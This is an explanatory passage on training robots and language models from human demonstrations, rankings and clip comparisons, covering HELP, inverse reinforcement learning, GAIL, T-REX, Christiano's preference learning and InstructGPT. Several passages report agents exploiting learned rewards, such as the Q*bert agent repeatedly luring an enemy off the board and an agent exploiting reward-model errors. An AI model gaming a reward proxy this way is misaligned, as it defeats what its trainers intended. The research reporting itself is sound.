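The largest savings in human time come from supervising many robots at once. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had two people look after twelve robots, which comes to 10 minutes of human work per robot-hour. A floor operator walked among the robots, reset the scenes and pressed a key when a robot needed help. A teleoperator wore a virtual-reality headset and took control of whichever robot the system connected. Remote control takes weeks or months to learn well, so the teleoperator did nothing else. The floor operator, who saw all the robots, could also set up the scenes where the policy failed most often.

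The robots did four laboratory jobs, such as moving test tubes between racks. After one or two rounds of training, they succeeded 80% of the time at putting a beaker in a refrigerator and at least 90% of the time at the other three. The number of beakers put away per hour rose from 10 to 19 in the first round and to 42 in the second.

After the first round, the robots succeeded more often but took longer per attempt. The corrections had taught them to recover from mistakes, and they now made and recovered from mistakes that a good operator would have avoided. Training on whole successful attempts would have reinforced this habit, so Zhai and colleagues used a model to cut each recording into pieces and keep only those that made progress or recovered from an error. With the same number of human corrections, adding these pieces made the gain in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large. The model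 needed labelled data of its own, a dataset with 375,172 annotations of progress, but it can be reused for many later tasks.

Larger fleets follow the same pattern. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on 16 two-armed robots, using the robots' own attempts and occasional human takeovers. The policy reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea, typically after a few hours of real-world interaction. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training with up to 96 robots and no further corrections from experts. This removes the need for skilled operators, but people still have to put objects back and keep the robots running.

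### A stronger model as the expert

Language models can use the DAgger idea without human corrections if a stronger model is available to act as the expert. This method is on-policy distillation. The weaker model, or student, writes an answer. The stronger model, or teacher, reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The grade for a token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

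If both models give a token a probability of 50%, its grade is 0. If the student gives it 50% and the teacher 5%, its grade is −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to write that token in that context. The student gets feedback on every token of the texts it writes.

This partly corrects the overconfidence described in the previous section. Suppose that for each minor poet, the teacher assigns 95% probability to the correct birth year and 1% to "I don't know", and splits the remaining 4% among the other 49 years in a 50-year range. The student can only narrow the year to that range. If it imitates the teacher's answers, it learns to say "I don't know" 1% of the time. If it instead maximises the average grade of its own answers, it says so about 18% of the time, because the teacher gives each wrong year less than 0.1%. It still guesses in most cases. Once the student has written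 a wrong year, the teacher grades the following words as a continuation of that year, so an invented detail that fits can still get a good grade.

The cost is mostly computing. The teacher only has to read the answer, which is faster than writing it because it can process all the tokens at once. Suppose each of the 640,000 answers in the estimate of scoring costs has 400 tokens, and the teacher costs $2 per million tokens. Grading all 256 million tokens would then cost about $500, plus the computing for the student. A person labelling every token at 4 seconds each would need 142 working years. Even if people gave only one score per answer, the work would take the 10,700 hours estimated earlier and cost over $500,000 at $50 an hour.

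The trainer needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models often withhold. It also helps if the teacher and the learner divide text into the same tokens, since otherwise the teacher's grades don't correspond to the learner's tokens. A trainer without the probabilities can still ask another model to judge whole answers, but that method has different weaknesses.

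On-policy distillation needs a teacher that already does the task well, because it trains the student to match what the teacher would write, including the teacher's errors, and doesn't reward it for doing better. Someone therefore has to train the first teacher another way, using human writing, human judgements or automatic checks. Developers can then use that teacher to train many smaller and cheaper models with little further human work. But if people want answers in a style that no existing model has learned, they have to start by demonstrating or judging that style themselves.

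## Inferring the goal behind demonstrations

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward from the demonstrations, and the agent trains on that reward. This takes far more computation than behavioural cloning but no more human time, because the program can use the inferred reward to score every later step.

A reward can also be more useful than a set of copied actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention that a reward can carry over to new environments and let an agent outperform the people it learned from. A reward may also suit an agent whose body differs from the expert's. The clumsy agent in Christiano's block tower example fails if it copies the expert's fast movements, but it would learn to stack slowly if it were rewarded for towers that stay up.

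### Fitting a reward to people's choices

People don't always choose the best option, so the program needs a model of how a reward leads to behaviour. The standard one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In its simplest form, it makes a trajectory ξ exponentially more likely as its total reward rises:

P(ξ) = exp(w · Φ(ξ)) / Z.

As before, Φ(ξ) lists measurable features of the trajectory and w gives their weights in the reward. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution has the highest entropy of the many that would reproduce the demonstrator's average features, so it assumes as little as possible beyond those averages.

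The program finds the weights by repeating this loop:

1. It works out how an agent that follows the model would behave with the current weights.
2. It compares the average features of that behaviour with those of the demonstrations.
3. It changes the weights in proportion to the difference, Φ(demonstrations) − Φ(model), and starts again. When the averages match, it stops.

Suppose taxi drivers can take a 20-minute or a 30-minute route, and choose the faster one 80% of the time. Their trips last 22 minutes on average. If the only feature is duration and its weight starts at 0, the model gives each route a 50% probability, for an average of 25 minutes. The drivers' average is 3 minutes shorter, so the weight becomes negative. At about −0.14 per minute, the model also gives the faster route an 80% probability, and the updates stop. If a 25-minute route opens, the model with the same weight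 predicts that 57% of drivers will take the fastest route, 29% the new one and 14% the slowest. A policy trained only to copy the drivers' turns would have no data on the new road.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) trained such a model in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, using GPS traces of more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. The drivers did not have to give any special demonstrations. The researchers used the model to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a half-finished trip.

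A computer can quickly work out the model's behaviour on a road map. For a robot or a video game, this first step of the loop takes a whole reinforcement learning run, which the program has to repeat every time the weights change.

### Letting a discriminator supply the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoid these repeated runs by improving the reward and the policy in turns. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Its output D(s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s came from the learner. Each round has three steps:

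1. The learner makes some attempts at the task.
2. The discriminator trains on these attempts and the demonstrations.
3. The policy takes one small training step with −log D(s, a) as its reward.

The reward is 0.11 when the discriminator assigns a 90% probability that an action came from the learner, and 2.3 when it assigns 10%. A learner that drifts away from the expert's path receives little reward there, so it practises getting back. The method therefore counters compounding error without asking the expert for corrections.

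Ho and Ermon tested it on simulated bodies. The table shows average scores with the smallest set of demonstrations they tried for each task. Each demonstration contained about 50 situation-action pairs.

| Task | Demonstrations | Steps of practice | Cloning | Adversarial imitation | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 4 | 25 million | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant (four-legged walking) | 4 | 25 million | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
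| Humanoid (walking) | 80 | 75 million | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (moving an arm to a target) | 4 | 10 million | −11 | −32 | −4 |

The larger sets had up to 25 demonstrations, or 240 for Humanoid. Cloning caught up considerably on some tasks, but with 240 demonstrations it still scored only 5,661 on Humanoid. On Reacher, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the adversarial method.

Scoring 25 million steps by hand at 4 seconds each would take about 14 working years, but the discriminator scored them all after learning from 200 recorded actions. That much practice is still a serious burden outside a simulator, because a real robot taking 20 actions a second would have to move for two weeks without a break. Ho and Ermon expected starting from a cloned policy to shorten this considerably. Their experts were programs trained on a written reward, so the tests don't show how many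 demonstrations the method needs from less consistent human experts.

The method gives up some of the advantages of inferring a reward. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the discriminator can do no better than output 50% every time. Every action then earns the same reward, so the reward is no use for training a different robot or improving on the expert. The reward −log D is also always positive, so it can favour long attempts, as the overly kind trainer in the corridor did. This bias helps in walking tasks where a fall ends the attempt.

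A discriminator is harder to control when it works from images, because it can pick up on details unrelated to skill. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tried adversarial imitation on eight Atari games. For each game, they gave it ten demonstrations from their best demonstrator policy. In seven games, the resulting agent scored below the average of all the demonstrators, most of which were worse than the one it imitated.

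### When several rewards fit

The five-square corridor shows how ambiguous behaviour can be, even though the agent has to choose a direction in only three squares. Suppose a charger is at the right-hand end and a demonstrator walks right from every square. This earns the highest possible total under every reward in the table. The rewards differ once someone moves the charger to the left-hand end.

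| Reward | Best behaviour after the charger moves |
|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the charger | Walk left to the charger |
| 1 for each step right, −1 for each step left | Walk right, away from the charger |
| −1 for entering the left-hand end | Never go to the charger |
| 0 everywhere | Anything |

The exponential model rules out a reward of 0 everywhere, because the demonstrator would then step left as often as right. But it can't distinguish a preference for the charger from a preference for walking right. From any starting square, the reward for direction totals 4 more for attempts that end on the right than for those that end on the left, so for finished attempts it makes exactly the same predictions as a reward of 4 for reaching the charger.

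The remedy is to move the charger and watch the demonstrator again. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that this kind of ambiguity disappears if an optimal demonstrator is observed in enough different environments. Ten demonstrations in ten kitchen arrangements are therefore likely to be more useful than ten in the same arrangement, even if they take a little longer to set up.

New arrangements help less with situations that the demonstrator always avoids. The fitting loop lowers the reward for whatever the learner does more often than the expert. If a kitchen robot sometimes drops plates and sometimes takes a roundabout path to the sink, the loop lowers the reward for both, but the recordings contain no evidence that dropping plates is much worse. An agent with the expert's abilities may never have to choose between the two, but a clumsier one may have to constantly.

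Having few demonstrations makes the problem worse. Ho and Ermon point out that an algorithm that matched the recordings exactly would avoid every action missing from them, including good ones. The discriminator instead generalises from the recorded actions to similar ones, but its output is unreliable for actions far from the recordings.

### Mistakes and aims

The exponential model treats mistakes as random slips, but many human mistakes are habits. Suppose a driver always takes a familiar route whose total reward is 1 lower than that of the only alternative. Under the model, the driver would choose this route on 27% of trips. The chance of choosing it ten times in a row is about one in 500,000, so the program will infer that the driver likes the route, and recording more trips will strengthen that inference.

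Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem is more general than one poor model. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, where the planner is everything that turns the person's aims into actions, including all biases. The person in the corridor may want the charger and plan well, want to avoid it and plan so badly that they always choose the worst option, or want nothing and walk right automatically. All three explanations predict every step correctly. Moving the charger doesn't help tell them apart, because for any behaviour in any set of environments there is a version of each explanation that fits.

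Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably reveal their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a few characters to the program, so an explanation that gives the person the opposite goals is about as simple as the true one. An explanation in which the person acts automatically, without pursuing a goal, can be simpler still, since it needs only a description of the behaviour.

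A realistic explanation has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect realistic explanations to be more complicated than the absurd ones, though they give only an informal argument for this step.

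Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from what he calls the easy goal inference problem, which assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He thinks that even then, nobody knows how to work out what the person wants. Machine learning normally selects the model that predicts best, but a model that predicts human behaviour perfectly only imitates it. To do better than the person, an agent needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano calls this model of error "the main affair" and doubts that it is any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

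These arguments apply to inference from behaviour alone. In practice, a trainer usually knows a good deal about the demonstrator's aims and can ask about the rest. People also often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Christiano accepts that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains where people act more or less rationally. It can work for driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

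A more realistic error model can extend that range. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models a person as planning a little, acting, and then planning again. Their system can infer goals even from actions that don't achieve them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite other work that infers specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the person's preferences.

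But a wrong error model can lead to bad decisions. Suppose someone takes one coin now instead of three ten steps later. If the program assumes a discount factor of 0.99, the later coins should be worth 2.7 coins now to that person, so it infers that the person barely wants them. If the person's actual discount factor is 0.85, the three coins feel like only 0.6 now, and the person may want all three but find it hard to wait. An agent trained on the mistaken inference would leave the coins behind. More demonstrations wouldn't reveal the error, because the person makes the same choice every time. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of the person's reward can likewise lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

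A trainer can look for errors in the inferred reward by showing the demonstrator what the agent does when it optimises that reward. The reward probably doesn't match the demonstrator's aims if they prefer their own attempt. If they prefer the agent's, the program may have been right to treat part of the demonstration as a mistake.

### Ranking imperfect demonstrations

A mediocre driver can often tell which of two drives went better. Brown and colleagues use such judgements in T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A network learns to assign rewards to situations so that better demonstrations get higher totals. A reward of 0 everywhere would give all demonstrations the same total, so a single pair of unequal demonstrations rules it out. If the network learns what makes the better demonstrations better, an agent trained on its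 rewards can take that further and outperform the best demonstration.

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 demonstrations from a program at different stages of its training. In most games they cut these into 6,000 pairs of short clips and labelled each pair with the ranking of the full demonstrations its clips came from. The agent then trained for 50 million frames without any further judgements. It beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and scored more than twice as much in four. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the agent scored 221.

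A high score doesn't prove that the network inferred the right goal. In Q*bert the agent scored 32,346 points, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, but the learned reward predicted the scores of other attempts poorly. The agent had found that it could repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. In Hero, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and the agent scored 0. In all three games, plots showed a weaker relationship between the learned reward and the true score. Someone without a true score could hold back a few ranked attempts, preferably including some better than the demonstrations, and check whether the network ranks them correctly.

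These rankings came from the game's own score. When crowdworkers compared the demonstrations instead, the majority of six votes agreed with the score for only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. The agent still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Twelve demonstrations make 66 pairs, so six votes on every pair would be 396 judgements per game. That is far fewer than the 5,500 comparisons Christiano and colleagues used, although watching two long demonstrations takes more time than watching two short clips.

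A separate test used demonstrations by human beginners, again ranked by the true score. The agent clearly beat the best demonstration in three of five games, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman.

Researchers can sometimes rank demonstrations without judging them. For three simulated running tasks, Brown and colleagues ordered the demonstrations by when the program had produced them during its training, assuming that later ones were better. The results were mostly about as good as with the true ranking. A person who records their own practice could supply a ranking in the same way, if they improve.

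Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still partly applies to ranking, which assumes that people rank highly what they want. But that is much safer than assuming they act well. Ranking's main weakness in practice is that people stop giving judgements before the agent starts training, so no one can object when the agent discovers a kind of behaviour that the demonstrations never showed, as it did in Q*bert.

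### Expert answers for language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied these methods to language models that reason before they answer. An expert's poem or answer to a mathematics problem usually comes without the reasoning that led to it. Cloning can teach a model to write similar answers, but it provides no example of that reasoning.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) lets the model find its own reasoning with an adversarial method called RARO. The same language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons and writes an answer. As the critic, it compares this answer with the expert's and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for picking the expert's answer, and the policy earns one when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. If the critic declares a tie, each earns a smaller reward.

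The table compares this method with cloning the same expert answers and with training on an automatic check of correctness. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Task and model size | Cloning | RARO | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining four numbers to make 24 (1.5) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics problems (7) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's (7) | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not available |

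An automatic check is still the better choice where one exists. The method is meant for tasks like poetry, and on poetry it had a clear advantage over cloning. However, another language model, GPT-5, judged the poems, so it is uncertain how much human readers would prefer them.

Comparing each answer with an expert answer helps keep training stable. If the critic judges one answer at a time, its judgements become close to random once the policy becomes good, which makes the policy's rewards noisy. On mathematics problems with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, judging single answers reduced accuracy from 41.3% to 36.9%. Without a store of old answers to keep the critic from forgetting what it learned earlier, accuracy fell to 35.4%.

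*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. A discriminator could easily learn to recognise the expert's writing style instead of good reasoning. The method therefore counts the model's own attempts as good examples if they reach the expert's final answer, and adds copies of the expert's reasoning with deliberate errors as bad examples. When the final answer is a number or a multiple-choice option, matching it is close to an automatic check, so the results may not carry over to essays or poems.

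The method beat cloning in seven of the nine combinations of three models and three question sets, sometimes by only a point or two. Results depended heavily on how often the learned reward scored the reasoning. On school mathematics problems, one model answered 70.1% correctly after cloning, 85.8% with a reward based on the end of each answer, and only 38.4% with a reward for every token. Scoring every token gives the discriminator many more chances to be wrong, and the policy trains on every error.

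The token-level reward was still useful for finding mistakes. When Fanconi and colleagues inserted a single error into a correct solution, the largest drop in reward fell within seven tokens of it in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Using the reward to pick the highest-scoring of 16 finished answers, instead of picking one at random, also improved accuracy in 26 of 27 tests and took no extra human time.

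A rising learned reward during training is weak evidence of progress, and so is discriminator accuracy falling towards 50%, since both can happen while the model's answers get no better. Fanconi and colleagues noticed this because they regularly tested the model on questions with known answers. For work without known answers, a person would have to judge a small sample of the model's output from time to time.

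## Comparing short clips and training a reward model

T-REX uses only rankings made before the agent starts training. The 2017 method from Christiano and colleagues needs no demonstrations, and people compare clips of the agent's behaviour throughout training.

### From choices to rewards

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's scores.
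2. The software cuts pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the person's answers.

The agent keeps practising with the current reward model while the person compares clips, and the model changes as new answers arrive. The Atari clips lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds, and the clips of simulated robots lasted 1.5 seconds.

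The person judges whole clips, but the agent needs a reward for each step. The reward model therefore gives every step a number, and the sum over a clip stands for the clip's quality. If the sums for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 beats 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It has the same form as the exponential model of taxi drivers choosing between two routes. Elo ratings in chess also work this way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

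Suppose the sums are 3.0 and 1.5. The formula gives an 82% probability that the person will choose clip 1. But people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that an answer is random. The prediction becomes 0.9 × 82% + 5%, or 79%, and it cannot exceed 95%, however large the gap between the sums.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the log loss from behavioural cloning applied to the person's choices:

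loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 beats 2) + μ₂ log P(2 beats 1)].

The sum runs over all stored comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are ½. The software discards "can't tell" answers. In the example, the comparison adds 0.24 to the loss if the person chose clip 1 and 1.54 if they chose clip 2. Either way, training raises the chosen clip's sum and lowers the other's, but the unexpected answer has a much stronger effect.

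One comparison can't show which of the 25 steps made a clip better. In the five-square corridor, suppose a person prefers a clip of two steps right to a clip of one step right and one step left. If the reward depends only on direction, the step right that both clips share cancels out, so the preference must come from the other step. In a game, other differences between clips tend to average out over hundreds of comparisons. People more often prefer clips in which the agent shoots an enemy ship, so the network learns to give a high reward to frames that show a hit, and it can then do so in footage that nobody has watched.

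The formula uses only the difference between the two sums, so adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change its predictions. The software therefore rescales the rewards to an average of 0 and a fixed spread before the agent trains on them.

### Results with people and simulated judges

For most tasks, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who were unfamiliar with the algorithm. The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and, for Atari, played the game for five minutes. They then had to pick the clip "in which better things happen", ignoring how the agent got into its situation. The experimenters blacked out the score display so that the reward model couldn't read it. They also ran the method with a simulated judge, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward.

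On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the simulated judge, they did slightly better, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful as a simulated one and equally useful. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human comparisons were more useful than simulated ones. People had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright, and this instruction turned out to help.

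The seven Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons each, and the results were mixed. With the simulated judge, the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 comparisons. They took longer to come close on Seaquest and Q*bert, and never did on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones, so 5,500 human labels would be about as useful as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest the gap may come from labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and irregular working hours, which bunched the labels together at certain stages of training.

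In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. With human labels, the agent never learned to clear the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, people's judgements were more useful than the game's score. The agent rarely overtakes another car by random exploration, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

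The method is meant for tasks without a score. The experimenters taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, with about 900 comparisons. They used 800 comparisons to teach another robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to stay level with the traffic. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the result was much less elegant.

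People saw only a small share of what the agents did. The 5,500 Atari comparisons, each between two 25-step clips, covered at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million in a run. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips make 45 minutes of footage, about 1% of the 70 hours the robot practised in simulation.

More labels don't always help, because the reinforcement learning algorithm can limit performance. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) repeated the method with DQN, which estimates the value of each action. The 2017 experiments used A3C, which adjusts the policy directly. Both columns show approximate scores with a simulated judge.

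| Game | DQN, 6,800 comparisons | A3C, 5,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Someone whose agent has stopped improving could therefore try a second algorithm on the labels they already have before paying for more.

### Which clips to show, and when

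Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Longer clips give people more context, but each comparison still yields only one answer, which the model must spread over more steps. Judging time hardly changes with length for very short clips, but beyond a certain length it grows roughly in proportion. The experimenters chose the shortest clips in that proportional range. The right length depends on how quickly people can tell whether the agent is doing well, and for a game like Q*bert it may be more than two seconds.

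Choosing pairs by how much reward models disagree about them has not reliably worked better than choosing at random. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and showed people the ones on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than random choice. Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than random choice and dropped it because it also slowed training.

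One possible reason is that the models may disagree about a pair because it is hard to judge, so a person can't judge it reliably either. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a clip in which the robot hardly moves. Their method looks for pairs in which the gripper moves a lot in both clips and in different directions. They added it to PEBBLE, a widely used comparison method from 2021 that lets the agent explore before the first question and rescores its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. Average success on six simulated tasks rose from 53% to 86%. With another base method, it rose from 54% to 97%.

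Part of that gain comes from a second change, a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations similar to ones the judge preferred. The judge in these tests was also a program that knew the true reward, so no pair was hard for it to compare. The tests therefore can't show whether people give better answers when the pairs are easier, which was one of the main reasons for choosing easier pairs.

A method that picks one pair at a time also has to wait for each answer before choosing the next. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose a batch of pairs that are informative together. Several people can then label the batch at once, which shortens the wait but may not reduce the hours of work.

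The timing of the questions also matters. Both Atari studies collected 500 comparisons before the main training began, then requested them less and less often. The rate halved over the first 5 million steps and fell to about an eleventh of its starting value by 50 million. The early comparisons make the reward model usable. Without the later ones, an agent can learn to exploit the model's errors.

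Ibarz and colleagues had people label new clips about every six hours. At that pace, a run of 50 million steps took about ten days, and each labelling session averaged 150 comparisons. Their contractors made about 750 comparisons an hour, so a typical session took 12 minutes. Such a run requires someone to be available several times a day for more than a week, even though the total labour is only about nine hours.

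A trainer can check whether the reward model is learning by testing it on comparisons held back from training. A model that predicts 50% for every pair has a loss of 0.69 per comparison, so a held-out loss that stays near 0.69 suggests that the clips or the answers carry little information. But even a perfect model has a loss of 0.69 on a tie, so the trainer has to allow for the share of ties. A high loss can also be harmless. In one of Ibarz and colleagues' Enduro experiments, the agent played well even though the loss was more than four times the lowest possible value. The simulated judge had distinguished between clips that differed by a single point, while the reward model had learned the important events, such as crashes.

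### Comparisons or scores

A comparison doesn't show how much better the preferred clip is. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, two clips with rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as two with rewards of 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if it is also trained on pairs that link the values in between. In Seaquest, the comparisons didn't capture how much more bringing a full load of divers to the surface is worth than shooting enemies.

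Christiano and colleagues still preferred comparisons because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them. They also used a simulated judge that makes no mistakes to test which kind of label is easier for a network to learn from. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting each clip's true total reward, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari, where they had replaced every reward with its sign, neither was consistently better.

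*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods with 20 participants, who each spent 30 minutes rating single clips of a simulated robot as good or bad and another 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips. A rating took 4.3 seconds on average and a comparison took 6.9. On a running task where the clips looked very similar, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. On the two tasks with a measurable score, agents trained on ratings did about as well as agents trained on comparisons, or better. Participants found comparisons more demanding, although they liked both methods equally.

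The method sorts the clips by total predicted reward and places the boundary so that the share of good clips matches the person's. If someone calls 30 clips out of 100 good, the boundary lies between the 30th and 31st highest totals. Raters therefore don't need to have the same standards, and a strict and a lenient rater can lead to similar reward models. Using more than two categories can also help. When one of the researchers rated clips on scales with two to eight categories, three to seven worked better than two or eight.

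Ratings become less useful as the agent improves. When nearly every clip is good, most get similar ratings, but people can still say which of two clips is better. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings, which quickly teach the agent roughly what to do, and then using comparisons to refine its behaviour.

A trainer can also turn scores into comparisons, as Ji and Chen did with live feedback. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), people score whole attempts from 0 to 10. The software can then compare any two attempts, so 300 scores give 44,850 possible pairs. It treats a smaller difference in score as weaker evidence. For a difference of half a point, the label gives a 92% probability that the higher-scoring attempt is better, and for five points it gives 99%.

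With a simulated judge, this method matched or beat PEBBLE on four tasks, even though PEBBLE received more than three times as many labels. But a person would have had to watch about as much footage for either method, because each score covered an attempt of 250 or 300 steps, while each comparison covered two clips of 50 steps. A few real users also gave about 300 scores each to train a simulated robot to press a button. To help them score consistently, the screen showed four earlier attempts and their scores, so scoring still involved some comparison.

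### Why demonstrations usually come first

People can only choose between clips of what the agent actually does. If an untrained agent makes no progress, all its clips are about equally bad and people's choices carry little information. Comparisons are also slow, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate that an hour of human work conveys only a few hundred bits.

Their remedy combines demonstrations and comparisons:

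1. An expert plays the game, and behavioural cloning trains a first policy.
2. The policy plays, and people compare clips of its play.
3. The reward model trains on these comparisons.
4. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, while people keep comparing new clips.

The expert recorded 12 to 84 minutes of play for each of nine Atari games. The full set of 6,800 comparisons took about nine hours, so the demonstrations added little human time. Agents trained with demonstrations typically needed half the human time to reach the same level. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which need a lot of exploration, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q*bert, agents trained on demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than agents trained on 6,800 comparisons alone. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode of play, helped significantly.

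The comparisons let the agent outperform its demonstrator. About 1,000 of them were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The software can also create extra labels without more human input by pairing a demonstration clip with a clip from the cloned policy and assuming that the demonstration is better. This helped in the three games where exploration was hardest, but not in Breakout, where the demonstrator had never used the best strategy, sending the ball behind the wall. In Enduro, the demonstrator played so poorly that any use of the demonstrations held the agent back.

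Most of these experiments used a simulated judge. When contractors judged the clips instead, results were similar in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors mislabelled 5–10% of the pairs, which did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge. They also had different goals from the games' designers. They punished deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, although deaths don't lower the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Someone who wanted the highest score would have to tell the judges so.

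Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, used a more recent version of this sequence in Bleeding Edge, a 3D console game. At the start of a match, players run to one of three jump pads, which launch them into the main area. The researchers wanted an agent that always uses the same pad.

| Stage | Human data | Attempts that reach any pad |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning general play | 9,875 hours of recorded matches | 56% |
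| Cloning selected examples | 300 successful attempts | 89% |

Jelley and colleagues next trained a reward model that reused the cloned agent's network, which could already identify the important things on the screen. The model needed only about 100 comparisons to predict more than 90% of held-out choices correctly. A version that used random features instead did worse at every number of comparisons tested. They estimate that a person could make 100 comparisons in under an hour, but a program made all of them in the experiment. After about a day of further training, the agent reliably chose the left pad.

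Training the agent to choose the right pad was harder, and after a day it succeeded only about 40% of the time. The selected examples had made its behaviour less varied. When it started on the right-hand side, it almost never ran to the right pad, so it had almost no successes there to learn from. To fix this without further labels, the agent cloned the fifth of its recorded attempts that the reward model scored highest, then went on practising. It then learned to use the right pad in the same amount of training time.

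### The recipe for language models

Jelley and colleagues took this sequence from language models. The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, released in 2022. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model was first trained to imitate them. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then used its scores to train the language model on about 31,000 further prompts.

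The 2017 formula applies to language models almost unchanged. Because the whole answer counts as one action, the reward model gives it a single number instead of summing rewards over steps. Developers usually build the reward model from the language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a number, so the reward model can use what the language model has learned about text.

Current models still learn from example answers and comparisons, but less of the training signal now comes from people because automatic checks and AI models supply much of it. Companies rarely publish how many human labels they use, so InstructGPT's numbers are a poor guide to how many a project needs today. Asghari and colleagues' results suggest that a well-run project could need far fewer.

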